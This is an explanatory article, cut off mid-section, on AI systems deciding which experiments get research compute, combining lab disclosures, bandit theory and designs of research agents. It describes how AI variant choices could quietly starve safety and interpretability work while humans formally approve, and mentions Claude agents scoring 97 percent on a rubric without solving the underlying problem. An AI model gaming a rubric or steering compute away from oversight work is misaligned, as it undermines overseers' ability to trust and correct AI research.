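# What gets lost when AI systems decide which research directions receive compute

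## What does it mean for an AI system to allocate research compute?

Research compute is the processor time that an AI lab uses for experiments, such as training a small model to test an idea or probing a finished one to see how it works. GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, provide this time. Every lab has a limited number of them, so it has to choose which experiments to run. For most of the field's history, researchers and their managers made that choice. AI systems now play a growing part in it, since they increasingly write the proposals, run the experiments and interpret the results.

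An AI system allocates research compute when its output determines, in practice, which experiments get GPU time. A person may still sign off on the system's list of experiments, but if they accept nearly every list, the AI system is doing the allocating, even if the person is formally responsible for it.

### Cheap proposals, expensive tests

The problem exists because ideas have become much easier to produce than to test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute, so the open question is which experiments are worth running. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes something similar. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, while use of the company's coding agents (AI models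 that write and run code over many steps to complete a task) also grew. OpenAI's stock of compute grew too, so the increase can't all be attributed to the agents. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

Suppose a lab has 100,000 GPU-hours a month for research, about what 140 GPUs supply running day and night. A typical test occupies eight GPUs for two and a half days, or roughly 500 GPU-hours, so the lab can run 200 tests a month. Ten agents that each write a proposal every five minutes will produce 200 proposals in 100 minutes and 19,200 in a 160-hour working month, so the lab can test about one in a hundred. Many of those proposals will be near-duplicates or plainly bad, which makes them easier to sort, but the lab still has to sort them.

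The lab works on four *research directions*, lines of work that could each involve many experiments. They are the choice of training data, reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and reward), a new model architecture, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Data gets 40 percent of the compute, reinforcement learning 30 percent, and the other two 15 percent each. The directions and their shares make up the lab's *portfolio*. The *allocator* is whatever decides which proposals or directions receive compute, and could be a research director, a committee, a fixed rule or an AI model. *Triage* is choosing which proposals to run before anyone knows their results.

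Statisticians model this kind of choice as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". The chooser repeatedly picks among options ("arms") and learns their payoffs only by trying them. In the example lab, each direction is an arm. Before the first trial, the allocator has only a *prior*, its estimate of what the direction is worth, perhaps drawn from published papers on similar ideas. After each run it receives a number, the *reward*, which it tries to raise. It can use the next 500 GPU-hours either on the direction that looks best now, which is *exploitation*, or on one it knows little about in order to learn more, which is *exploration*.

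Research differs from slot machines in its reward. A slot machine pays out coins, which are what the gambler wants. The lab wants better and safer models, perhaps years from now, but a run returns only a *proxy metric*, a measurable score that stands in for research value, such as accuracy on a benchmark or the error of a small model on unseen text. A better data mixture lowers that error within days, while a good interpretability result may not change it at all. If the allocator's reward is the error score, interpretability will appear to produce nothing of value.

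### Three levels of decision

"Allocating compute" covers decisions of very different size, and the evidence about automation differs for each.

| Level | What the allocator chooses | In the example lab |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Which version of an experiment to run | Which of twelve data mixtures to train a small model on |
| Project | Which project gets the next block of compute | Whether the next 5,000 GPU-hours go to the new architecture or to reinforcement learning |
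| Lab-wide | How to divide compute among capabilities, safety and other work | Whether interpretability keeps its 15 percent |

Capabilities research aims to make models able to do more, and safety research aims to make them behave as intended and to catch them when they don't. A lab may make variant choices hundreds of times a day but revisit the lab-wide split between the two kinds of research only a few times a year. So a lab can automate many of its variant choices before a manager sees any change in how the lab is run.

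### What the labs have disclosed

The most widely repeated number comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. As of August, Claude "leads" about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February.

The technical term "leads" comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The paper lists more than sixty tasks of a frontier lab and rates AI's part in each from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous). At level 3, "collaborates", the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction and the human still makes the decisions. At level 4, "leads", the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. That approval deserves some suspicion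 because, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the definition does not require the human to understand what they approve.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how Anthropic produced the figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and models carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated Claude's role, using a scale whose creators call their ratings "quite subjective". The steep rise since February is partly due to the cut-off, because a task that moves from a strong 3 to a weak 4 is then counted fully as one that Claude "leads".

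More than 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development work stood at "collaborates" or higher, and none of it was autonomous. Roughly two-thirds of the work was therefore at level 3, where people still make the decisions. The 26 percent figure also doesn't measure how much of the *deciding* Claude leads. An agent can lead an investigation into why a training run crashed when a person chose the run, its size and its place in the queue.

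OpenAI's figures from November 2026 have the same limit, because they are success rates on tasks that somebody had already chosen. Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in a report for TechRadar. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs and failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI said that humans are still central to AI development. Checking training runs comes closest to allocation, because an agent that watches a run is well placed to recommend stopping it, which would free compute for something else.

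Outsiders have had one close look, when METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to the website Globaia's summary of the findings, AI was speeding up the company's progress mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make major advances on its own in the parts of model training that matter most. That fits a lot of level 3 and some level 4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so the public can't check the findings very far.

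### Who decides at each level today

At the variant level, AI systems already make most of the choices in some projects. The clearest published case is an experiment from April 2026 in which Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open safety problem: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings and designed every experiment. The score was the fraction recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent, over 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of compute. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the 97 percent measures success at the rubric more than success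 at the problem. As evidence about who allocated, though, it is unambiguous: within that budget, the agents decided what to run. (How such agents search among variants is a subject of its own.)

Ordinary use looks less extreme. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that people typically made most of the planning decisions (what to do), while Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it). Those sessions come from users in many occupations, so they are only a rough guide to a research lab. OpenAI's data on its own researchers also show people staying involved, with over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needing at least one human intervention.

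People still make the decisions at the project level, at least formally. OpenAI wrote in September that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and determine whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. To support this, it sorted the text its coding agents produced by the kind of work the text served, using Epoch AI's list of tasks, whose first phase is "Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to allocate". High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of that text.

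That is only somewhat reassuring, because volume of text is a poor measure of influence over a budget. A bug fix may take thousands of words, while "the second approach looks more promising, scale that one" takes nine and may redirect a month of GPU time. If a researcher asks an agent to summarise twenty results and then funds the three that look best in the summary, the agent has done much of the triage, yet almost none of its output will count as planning. None of the published figures capture this kind of influence, which is probably where allocation at the project level is changing fastest.

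There is no public evidence that any lab has automated the lab-wide allocation of compute. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that an AI system divides compute between its teams, and no other lab is known to have said so. Anthropic has published figures on how its compute was divided in one week. From 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute, and AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautions, in IT之家's account, that safety research often needs far less compute than frontier training, so the 6 percent understates the effort. The 12 percent is not interchangeable with the 26 percent, which is a share of work rather than compute. One week's figures also can't show whether anyone chose that split.

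### How errors move up a level

A split can come about without anyone choosing it, because the higher levels depend on the lower ones for their evidence.

Return to the example lab, and suppose that with well-chosen variants, 20 percent of tests in every direction give a useful result. An AI allocator picks the variants. It does this well for data, reinforcement learning and architecture. For interpretability it favours variants that are easy to score, and only 10 percent of them turn out useful. This is purely a variant-level error, since the direction itself is as good as the others. Now let the lab set next month's shares in proportion to this month's useful results. If a direction *i* has share *s*ᵢ and success rate *p*ᵢ, its next share is

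*s*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σⱼ *s*ⱼ*p*ⱼ

Interpretability's new share is 0.15 × 0.10, divided by (0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.20), or about 8 percent. It falls to about 4 percent a month later and is below half a percent after six months. By then the lab has almost no safety research left, although no person or model ever judged that it should shrink.

No real lab follows a formula so rigidly, and a sensible research director would make allowances for a slow field. But the director can't correct the error without knowing where it is, and the record of 3 useful results from 30 tests isn't enough to locate it. A poor direction would produce that record, and so would a good direction with badly chosen variants. Telling them apart requires information about the tests the allocator didn't run, which nobody has.

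The queue can also shift compute between directions. Idle GPUs cost money, so when one direction has no approved experiment ready, another direction uses its slot. Suppose agents can write and score reinforcement-learning proposals unaided, while each interpretability proposal waits two days for a person to check it. Interpretability then uses less than its 15 percent, even though the official split hasn't changed.

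OpenAI has published figures showing how readily compute moves like this. In August 2026 it placed new security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Over the following week, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation for other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. Those percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. People imposed the restrictions deliberately and, by OpenAI's account, researchers found the new uses for the compute, so this is not an example of an AI allocator going wrong. It does show that restricting one kind of work can quickly shift compute to another without a new lab-wide decision.

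A lab can block both routes by fixing the split and reserving each direction's unused hours for that direction. The variant-level error then stays inside interpretability, which gets 3 useful results a month instead of the 6 it could have had. That protection lasts until the next budget review, when the people who set the split will look at what each direction has produced.

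## How should a compute budget be divided among uncertain directions?

In 1968 John Gittins finished a doctoral thesis on allocating resources in chemical research. A chemical company can't fund every line of research, and it can learn what a line is worth only by funding some of it. Within a few years Gittins had a rule that exactly solves an idealised version of this problem. His rule and the bandit theory around it show how much exploration a lab's own goals justify, which gives a standard for judging any allocator. An allocator that explores less than those goals justify has an *exploitation bias*.

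### Ten blocks and two directions

Suppose a lab has ten blocks of compute and two research directions. Direction A reliably yields 0.5 units of research value per block. Direction B has a 0.2 probability of yielding 2 units in every block and a 0.8 probability of yielding nothing in any block. The lab can learn which is the case by spending one block on B.

A block of B is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units on average, less than a block of A. An allocator that compares averages will choose A ten times and collect 5 units. It will also learn nothing about B, so it will have no reason to reconsider.

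If the lab tries B first, there is a one-in-five chance that B turns out to be good and the lab stays with it for 20 units. Otherwise, the lab gets nothing from the first block and uses the remaining nine on A, for 4.5 units. The average is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 7.6 units. Trying B first is worthwhile because the lab can switch to A after one block, so compared with using A throughout, it risks losing only half a unit for a one-in-five chance of gaining 15.

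A slower trial is worth less. If it takes four blocks to find out whether B is good, a bad B leaves only six blocks for A, and the average falls to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.4. With *n* blocks left, this trial yields an average of 0.4*n* + 0.4(*n* − 4), compared with 0.5*n* from A, so it is worthwhile only if at least six blocks are left. The same trial can therefore be worth running at the start of a budget but not near its end, and an allocator that plans one month at a time will turn down trials that a lab planning for a year should want.

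That sum assumes that if B is good, its first four blocks count in full once the results are known. If those blocks produce only knowledge, the average drops to 4.8, and the lab should stay with A unless it has at least eleven blocks.

In experimental design, the *value of information* is the expected result of choosing after seeing some evidence, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. If the lab could learn whether B was good without using any compute, it could expect 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 units instead of 5, so the answer is worth 3 units. The lab gives up an average of 0.4 units to get the answer from the one-block trial, and 1.6 from the four-block trial. Real pilot experiments are noisy, so they provide only part of the answer.

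Information about an uncertain direction is valuable only if it could change the lab's decision. If A yielded 2.5 units per block, the lab would choose A whether or not B was good, so finding out about B would be worth nothing.

Under the theory, exploring can also be clearly the wrong choice. Singla (2022), in *Gittins' Index Theorem*, describes a company that earns 10 units of profit a year. It can put all its profit into research for five years, after which it has a 50 percent chance of earning 11 a year and a 50 percent chance of still earning 10. The research costs 50 units and adds half a unit a year on average, so it takes a century to pay for itself. If the company values next year's profit even 1 percent less than this year's, it should not do the research.

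### A price for each direction

A lab can compare every sensible plan by hand when it has two directions, but not when it has forty, each at a different stage. Gittins discovered that the lab can work out one number for each direction separately and fund whichever has the highest, without comparing every plan.

To find that number, imagine that the lab may either fund the direction or take a fixed payment per block instead, and can switch from the direction to the payment whenever it likes. The *Gittins index* is the payment at which the lab would be indifferent about which to start with. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, also writes it as a rate of return:

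*G* = max over τ of E[ Σ β*ᵗr*ₜ ] / E[ Σ β*ᵗ* ], summing from *t* = 0 to τ − 1

Here *r*ₜ is the reward from block *t*, and β, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which a reward's value shrinks for each block of delay. The stopping rule τ determines when the lab gives up, based only on what it has seen by then. The numerator is the discounted reward the lab expects before stopping, and the denominator is the discounted time it expects to spend.

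Setting β = 0.9 is equivalent to a 10 percent chance after every block that the whole programme ends, so it lasts ten blocks on average. A's index is 0.5. The best plan for B is to stop after one block if it is bad and continue if it is good. The expected reward is 0.2 × 2 × 10 = 4, the expected time is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 blocks, and the index is 4 / 2.8, or about 1.43. B's average is below A's, but its index is nearly three times as high. If it takes four blocks to learn whether B is good, its index falls to 0.84, still well above A's.

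Weber presents a short proof that solves the bandit problem. He also retells Peter Whittle's story of an eminent colleague who said it wasn't the sort of problem that could be solved. In the proof, a gambler keeps all the rewards but pays a charge for each block, equal to the lowest index the direction has had so far. On these terms, no policy can collect more in expected rewards than it pays in charges. Each direction's charges never rise, so always continuing the direction with the highest charge pays the most, counting early payments as worth more. That policy's expected rewards exactly equal its charges, so no other policy can collect more.

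The index gives an uncertain option extra value when there is still time to use what is learned from trying it. In Weber's example, also with β = 0.9, one drug has had 2 successes and 3 failures, for an estimated success rate of 43 percent, and another has had 6 successes and 7 failures, for an estimated 47 percent. The first drug still has a slightly higher index, because uncertainty adds about nine percentage points to its value and only about five to the second's. A doctor following the index would therefore give the next patient the first drug.

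### Rules that need less knowledge

Gittins indices take effort to compute, and they are only as good as the priors behind them. Much of the later theory therefore judges policies by their *regret*, the difference between what the allocator earned and what it would have earned by funding the best direction every time. If direction *i* falls short of the best by Δᵢ per test, and the allocator funds it *T*ᵢ times in *n* tests, then

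regret = Σᵢ Δᵢ E[*T*ᵢ]

In the two-direction example, always choosing A has a regret of 15 when B is good and 0 when B is bad, or 3 on average. Trying B first has an average regret of 0.4.

The simplest policy is to test every direction the same number of times, then commit to the one that performs best. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, show that the ideal length of the testing phase depends on the gap between the directions' expected payoffs, which the lab doesn't know when it has to choose that length. They also report that in the long run, on standard problems, even a perfectly tuned version of this policy has twice the regret of the best policies.

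An *upper confidence bound*, or UCB, avoids a fixed testing phase. The allocator gives each direction the highest value that its record plausibly allows, and funds the direction with the highest bound:

UCBᵢ = averageᵢ + √(2 log(1/δ) / *T*ᵢ)

The first term is the direction's average result so far. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the direction is tested more, and δ is roughly the chance that the bound is too low. The formula suits results whose noise has a standard deviation of about one unit. Lattimore and Szepesvári set δ = 1/*n*² in the basic version they analyse. If each test counts only as useful (1) or not (0), there is less noise and the bonus halves, to √(log *n* / *T*ᵢ).

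The example lab runs 2,400 tests a year. The table applies UCB to its first month of results, when badly chosen variants lowered interpretability's results.

| Direction | Tests | Useful | Average | Bonus | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 30 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Interpretability | 30 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
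| Training data | 80 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Dividing the budget in proportion to useful results nearly halved interpretability's compute. UCB, applied to the same record, ranks interpretability second, above the two directions that get most of the lab's compute, because thirty tests are too few to show that a direction is poor.

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 out of concern for patients in medical trials, explores through random draws instead of a bonus for uncertainty. The allocator keeps a probability distribution for the value of each direction, draws one value at random from each, and funds the direction with the highest draw. It then updates that direction's distribution with the result. A direction with a 20 percent chance of being the best gets funded about 20 percent of the time. *Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* calls the method the industry standard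 and lists it as asymptotically optimal, meaning that over a very long run its regret is as low as any policy can achieve.

Ten blocks is a fairly short run for Thompson sampling. In the two-direction example, it tries B with probability 0.2 at each block until it has tried it once, so about 11 percent of the time it never tries B. It averages about 6.6 units, which is better than always choosing A but a full unit below trying B in the first block. A lab with only a few large experiments should plan them explicitly, as in the sums above, and keep Thompson sampling for choices it makes hundreds of times.

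### How often must a lab try a direction that looks inferior?

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that there is a limit to how quickly an allocator can safely lose interest. Their bound applies to every *consistent* policy, meaning one whose regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of *n*, whichever direction is really the best. This condition excludes a policy such as "always fund training data", which has no regret if data is best and enormous regret if it isn't. When results have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, a consistent policy must, in the long run, test a direction that falls short by Δ about

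2σ² log(*n*) / Δ²

times or more. As *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* explains, an algorithm has no way to know that an arm is inferior before playing it. Halving the gap between two directions quadruples the number of tests, so the most expensive directions to rule out are the ones that are nearly as good as the best.

Lattimore and Szepesvári give the matching formula for results that are either useful or not. If a direction has a 10 percent success rate and the best direction has 20 percent, the minimum for the weaker one is about 27 log *n* tests. For the example lab, which runs 2,400 tests in a year, that is about 212 tests, or 9 percent. The proportional rule would have given interpretability about 63 tests that year, nearly all in the first four months.

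The logarithm comes from the number of tests the lab needs to guard against bad luck. Suppose that interpretability is really as good as the other directions but has been unlucky. The probability that a direction with a 20 percent success rate succeeds in only 10 percent of *T* tests shrinks roughly as e^(−0.037*T*). If the lab wrongly drops the direction, it loses something on every later test, so the total loss is proportional to *n*. To keep the expected loss small, the lab has to go on testing until the probability of such bad luck is around 1/*n*, which happens when *T* is about log(*n*) / 0.037.

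The bound strictly holds only as *n* becomes very large, so 212 is only a guide. The share of compute that a weak direction needs also falls as the total number of tests grows, though the direction never stops being tested altogether. Over 24,000 tests, the same direction would need about 275, or just over 1 percent.

### When only the best result counts

Regret and the Gittins index both add up the results from every direction. This works for research on training data, where ten small improvements can all go into the same model. It works less well for a search for a new architecture, because the lab's next model will use only one architecture and the runners-up will add nothing to it.

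Economists and statisticians study this case as *Pandora's problem*. In Weber's version, Pandora has several closed boxes and knows the odds for the prize in each. She pays a fee for every box she opens, stops when she likes, and keeps only the largest prize. This problem also has an index solution. Without discounting, a box's index is the value *G* at which its fee equals the expected amount by which its prize exceeds *G*. Pandora opens boxes in decreasing order of index and stops once she holds a prize larger than the index of every unopened box.

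Suppose each box costs 1 unit to open. One certainly contains 12 units, and the other contains 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The safe box has the higher average, 12 against 10, but its index is only 11, since 12 − 11 = 1. The risky box has an index of 90, since 0.1 × (100 − 90) = 1, so Pandora should open it first. If it is empty, she loses only the fee and can still open the safe box. When only the best result counts, a direction's value depends mostly on its upper tail, so an allocator that ranks proposals by expected score can put them in the wrong order.

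Whether the proposals are independent also matters. Suppose the lab funds ten proposals, each with a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If all ten rest on the same idea and succeed or fail together, the chance is 10 percent. The expected number of breakthroughs is one in both cases, so an allocator that adds up expected successes scores the two portfolios equally.

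Most real portfolios fall between fully independent proposals and proposals that all succeed or fail together. Ten proposals might share an assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being true, with each having a 20 percent chance of success if it is true and none if it is false. Each then has a 10 percent chance of success, and the chance of at least one success is 45 percent. If the ten instead form two independent families of five near-copies, each family with a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one success is 19 percent.

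A weak proposal can therefore be a better choice than a strong one. Replacing one of the ten fully correlated proposals with an independent proposal that has only a 5 percent chance raises the chance of a breakthrough from 10 percent to 14.5 percent. An allocator that scores proposals one at a time would reject the replacement because it is half as promising as the others. Such scores leave out how a proposal's value depends on what else the lab is funding.

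Most small training runs are pilot experiments, which the lab runs for what it can learn and not for the models they produce. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a similar case, in which a researcher tests several versions of a drug on mice to find the best one for human trials, and doesn't count the outcomes for the mice. They call this *pure exploration* and measure it by *simple regret*, which is how far the version finally chosen falls short of the best. An allocator that tries to make every run score well will put too many runs into the current favourite, where another good score teaches the lab little, and too few into the rivals it hasn't yet ruled out.

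### Where research breaks the assumptions

All of these results take the reward as given, so they don't guarantee a good division of compute if the reward misses part of a direction's value. Research also differs from the standard model in ways that would matter even if the reward were perfect.

The bandit model starts with a fixed list of arms, but Whittle (1981) proved in *Arm-Acquiring Bandits* that funding the project with the highest Gittins index remains optimal when new projects continually appear, as they do in a lab. In research, however, new directions often come out of old ones. A failed attempt to make a model more accurate may expose a flaw in the benchmark and start a line of work on evaluation. To value the original project correctly, the allocator would have to include the value of the directions it might lead to, and nobody has a record of what would have come out of work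 the lab never funded.

Results also arrive late. In the basic algorithms, each reward arrives before the next choice is made, but a lab may have dozens of tests running at once. The UCB formula picks the same direction until a new result comes in, so an allocator that followed it literally would fill every free slot with that direction. Thompson sampling works better here because it makes a separate random draw for each slot. Lattimore and Szepesvári mention delayed rewards as one reason to use versions of UCB that choose in batches. These approaches can handle delays of days or weeks, but they don't help much if a training method's value only becomes clear two model generations later, long after the budget for the tests has run out.

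Gittins's theorem also assumes that a direction doesn't change while nobody works on it, but research directions do change. An interpretability method that failed on last year's small models may work on this year's larger ones, and a data-filtering trick may lose its value once every dataset includes it. Mathematicians call such problems *restless bandits*, which *Multi-armed restless bandits, index policies, and dynamic priority allocation* (Niño-Mora, 2010) introduces as a substantial extension of the classic model. No efficient method finds the best policy for these problems in general, so labs would have to rely on approximate indices. When payoffs drift, old test results become less informative, which doesn't happen in the standard model, so the case for trying a direction again gets stronger the longer a lab has left it alone.

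The most damaging assumption, when it is false, is that testing one direction reveals nothing about the others. Lattimore and Szepesvári warn that when taking one action does reveal something about others, an optimistic rule such as UCB may avoid an action that yields little reward but a lot of information, even when it is the best choice.

Suppose a lab has ten candidate training methods and knows that exactly one works, yielding 2 units per block. It could also spend one block on an interpretability study that yields nothing itself but shows which method works. With ten blocks, testing the methods one after another yields 11 units on average, while running the study first and then using the right method for nine blocks yields 18. But the lab knows the study's own reward is zero, so its Gittins index is zero and Thompson sampling would draw zero for it every time. The lab would never fund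 the study under either rule. To find that the study is worth 7 units, the allocator has to calculate the value of information across the whole portfolio, including how the study would change the choice among the ten methods.

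## How do research agents decide what to run?

Bandit theory assumes a list of options with a numerical score for each, but a research agent has to generate its own options, and before a run it has only a language model's estimate of how good they are. Published agents combine that estimate with a simple rule for using the scores from completed runs. In the three designs below, people set the task and the scoring metric and the agent chooses the experiments, so all three work at the variant level.

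### Keep the change if the score improves

The simplest design is Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small open-source program by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees. A coding agent gets one GPU, one file of training code for a small language model, and one metric, the model's error on unseen text. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Edit the file to try an idea, such as a new learning rate or a change of architecture.
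2. Train the model for exactly five minutes.
3. Compare its error with the lowest so far.
4. Keep the edit if the error fell, and otherwise restore the previous version.

That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The human writes a page of instructions and reads the log in the morning.

The language model picks one idea at a time, without ranking it against alternatives, and each new run builds on the best version so far. Computer scientists call this greedy search, or hill climbing. An adaptation of *autoresearch* for Apple computers lets a stuck agent go back to an earlier version, but only "very very sparingly (if ever)".

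A greedy rule misses improvements that look bad at first. Suppose larger training batches alone make the model worse, but combining them with a higher learning rate makes it better. An agent that tries the larger batches alone will discard them, and will find the combination only if it later makes both edits at once. A language model can make both edits because it can rewrite any part of the file, and it may have learned which settings work well together. Older automated tuning systems mostly relied on random variation or evolutionary algorithms. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered those systems, he replied that they were far weaker than a model that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments.

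In Karpathy's own trial, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or one in 35. Kahn reports that the same 20 changes made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster, so the gains weren't specific to the small model. The loop is still in use with much stronger models. *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026) ran it for 66 hours each with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to speed up a program that finds stable shapes for molecules.

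The evidence on whether greedy search makes results much worse is mixed. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) compared greedy search with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end, and found no benefit from annealing on small tuning tasks. However, it used only three runs per condition, and the language model's proposals stayed within a narrow range where the scores seemed to have a single peak and therefore no dead ends to escape.

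Better settings may still have existed outside the range. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), a second loop wrote new search rules that forced the agent to try directions it would otherwise have avoided. This improved the error score by an average of 0.045, compared with 0.009 for the ordinary loop. The results varied a lot between runs (±0.030), so the fivefold difference is only rough, but it suggests that the main weakness of a greedy loop may be the ideas it never proposes.

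### Choosing one of fifteen before the run

Autoresearch finds out that an idea is bad only by running it. This is tolerable when a run takes five minutes, but much less so when it takes five days. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026), published in August by a team mostly at Meta, adds a step that rejects most ideas before they reach a GPU.

Their agent starts from the highest-scoring solution so far and writes 15 possible modifications of it. A language model then judges the modifications two at a time in a knockout tournament, using each candidate's plan and code, along with earlier solutions and their scores. The agent runs only the winner, adds the result to its record and starts again. The judge compares pairs because the team had found language models unreliable at forecasting a score outright. In its prompt, which the team improved with an automatic optimiser,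 the judge is "a principal investigator allocating compute budget to one of two branches" and has to pick the branch that will lead to the better score after several more rounds of work.

In one version, the judge only reads. In the other, an agent first runs pilot experiments for about five minutes, typically with less data, fewer passes through it and a single validation split. Foster and colleagues told this agent it had 45 minutes, because agents given the real limit tended to stop early.

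The team tested both versions on 20 machine-learning tasks involving text or tables. They ran each version on every task with 10 random seeds and gave each attempt 24 hours on one H200, a data-centre GPU, or 4,800 GPU-hours per version. A score of 0 matches the worst result any agent had achieved on a task, and 1 matches the best published result when the benchmark came out.

An unguided agent, which in effect picks one of the 15 candidates at random, averaged 0.684. A judge that only read the candidates raised this to 0.711, and adding pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. For comparison, a "validation oracle" ran all 15 and kept the one with the best validation score, but only the winner's time counted against it. It scored 0.748. Reading alone achieved about 42 percent of the oracle's improvement, and reading plus pilots about 70 percent.

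The guided agents also matched the unguided agent's 24-hour score sooner, after 14.9 hours with reading alone and 15.5 hours with pilots. The 14.9-hour figure excludes the judge's running time, which was 0.66 hours over a full run. Counting that time lowers the final score only to 0.708. The advantage on any single task is modest. On a randomly chosen task, a random guided run beats a random unguided run about 59 percent of the time, and the 95 percent confidence intervals start just above 50 percent.

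Foster and colleagues tested the judge separately on 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs, where they already knew which candidate had led to the better score. Single models chose correctly 65 to 67 percent of the time, and a majority vote of three models 68 percent. When GPT-5 was the judge, pilot experiments raised accuracy from 65 percent to 78.5 percent with five minutes, 83 percent with half an hour and 84 percent with four hours.

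### What the knockout discards

A judge that is right two times out of three is useful, but a candidate has to win several comparisons in a row to be selected. A knockout of 15 candidates takes four rounds, with one candidate skipping the first. If the best candidate wins each of four rounds with probability 0.68, it is selected with probability 0.68⁴, or 21 percent. At 0.785, the accuracy with five-minute pilots, this rises to 38 percent. A random pick would find the best candidate 7 percent of the time.

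The judge therefore triples the chance of running the best candidate, but still discards it about four times out of five. Even a judge with 84 percent accuracy would eliminate the best candidate half the time.

If the example lab filled each of its 200 monthly tests with the winner of such a knockout, it would reject 2,800 of 3,000 proposals. The rejects would include the best candidate from about 157 of the 200 batches, or about 124 with pilots. The lab couldn't tell which batches those were, because rejected proposals have no results.

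Losing the best candidate sometimes does little harm. On the Meta team's tasks, even the oracle beat random choice by only 0.064, which suggests that many of the 15 candidates were nearly interchangeable. The loss would be much larger if one option were worth far more than all the others, as with Pandora's risky box.

Real survival odds could be higher or lower than these. The best candidate will often meet a much weaker opponent, especially in the early rounds, and should beat it more often than the average accuracy implies. On the other hand, the 1,000 test pairs left out near-ties. On a similar set that included them, GPT-5 was right only 59 percent of the time even with the improved prompt, and four rounds at that rate would leave the best candidate a 12 percent chance. (Losing to a near-tie, of course, costs little.)

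The accuracy figures also come from different conditions than the full experiment. The test pairs came from image, video and audio tasks, and the judges were large commercial models. The full experiment used text and tables, with the smaller Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. The labels also lean towards candidates with strong early scores, because the original search had followed those up more.

A judge's accuracy can also fall during a run. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) tested judges on pairs of proposed code changes from public logs of agents trying to improve published machine-learning methods. They counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the pair was reversed. Without a record of past attempts, judges were right 82.8 percent of the time at the start of a run but only 56.9 percent once three or more changes had succeeded, though they returned verdicts just as readily.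 At 56.9 percent accuracy, the best of 15 candidates would survive four rounds of comparison about 10 percent of the time. Showing the judge the most similar past attempts and their outcomes brought accuracy back to 83.5 percent. The Meta team's judge also sees earlier results, so it may lose less accuracy than a judge with no history.

The calculation also assumes that every best candidate has the same chance of winning a round. Suppose instead that half of them are of a familiar kind and win 86 percent of their rounds, while the other half are unfamiliar and win 50 percent because the judge can only guess about them. The average is still 68 percent, and overall survival rises to 30 percent. But average accuracy doesn't show that the familiar ones survive 55 percent of the time and the unfamiliar ones 6 percent, no better than under a random pick.

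### Exploring less as the budget runs out

The Meta team's agent always builds on its highest-scoring solution, so its judge chooses only among changes to that solution. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, UC San Diego and Johns Hopkins, September 2026) keeps several lines of work open, and its choice among them depends on how much budget is left.

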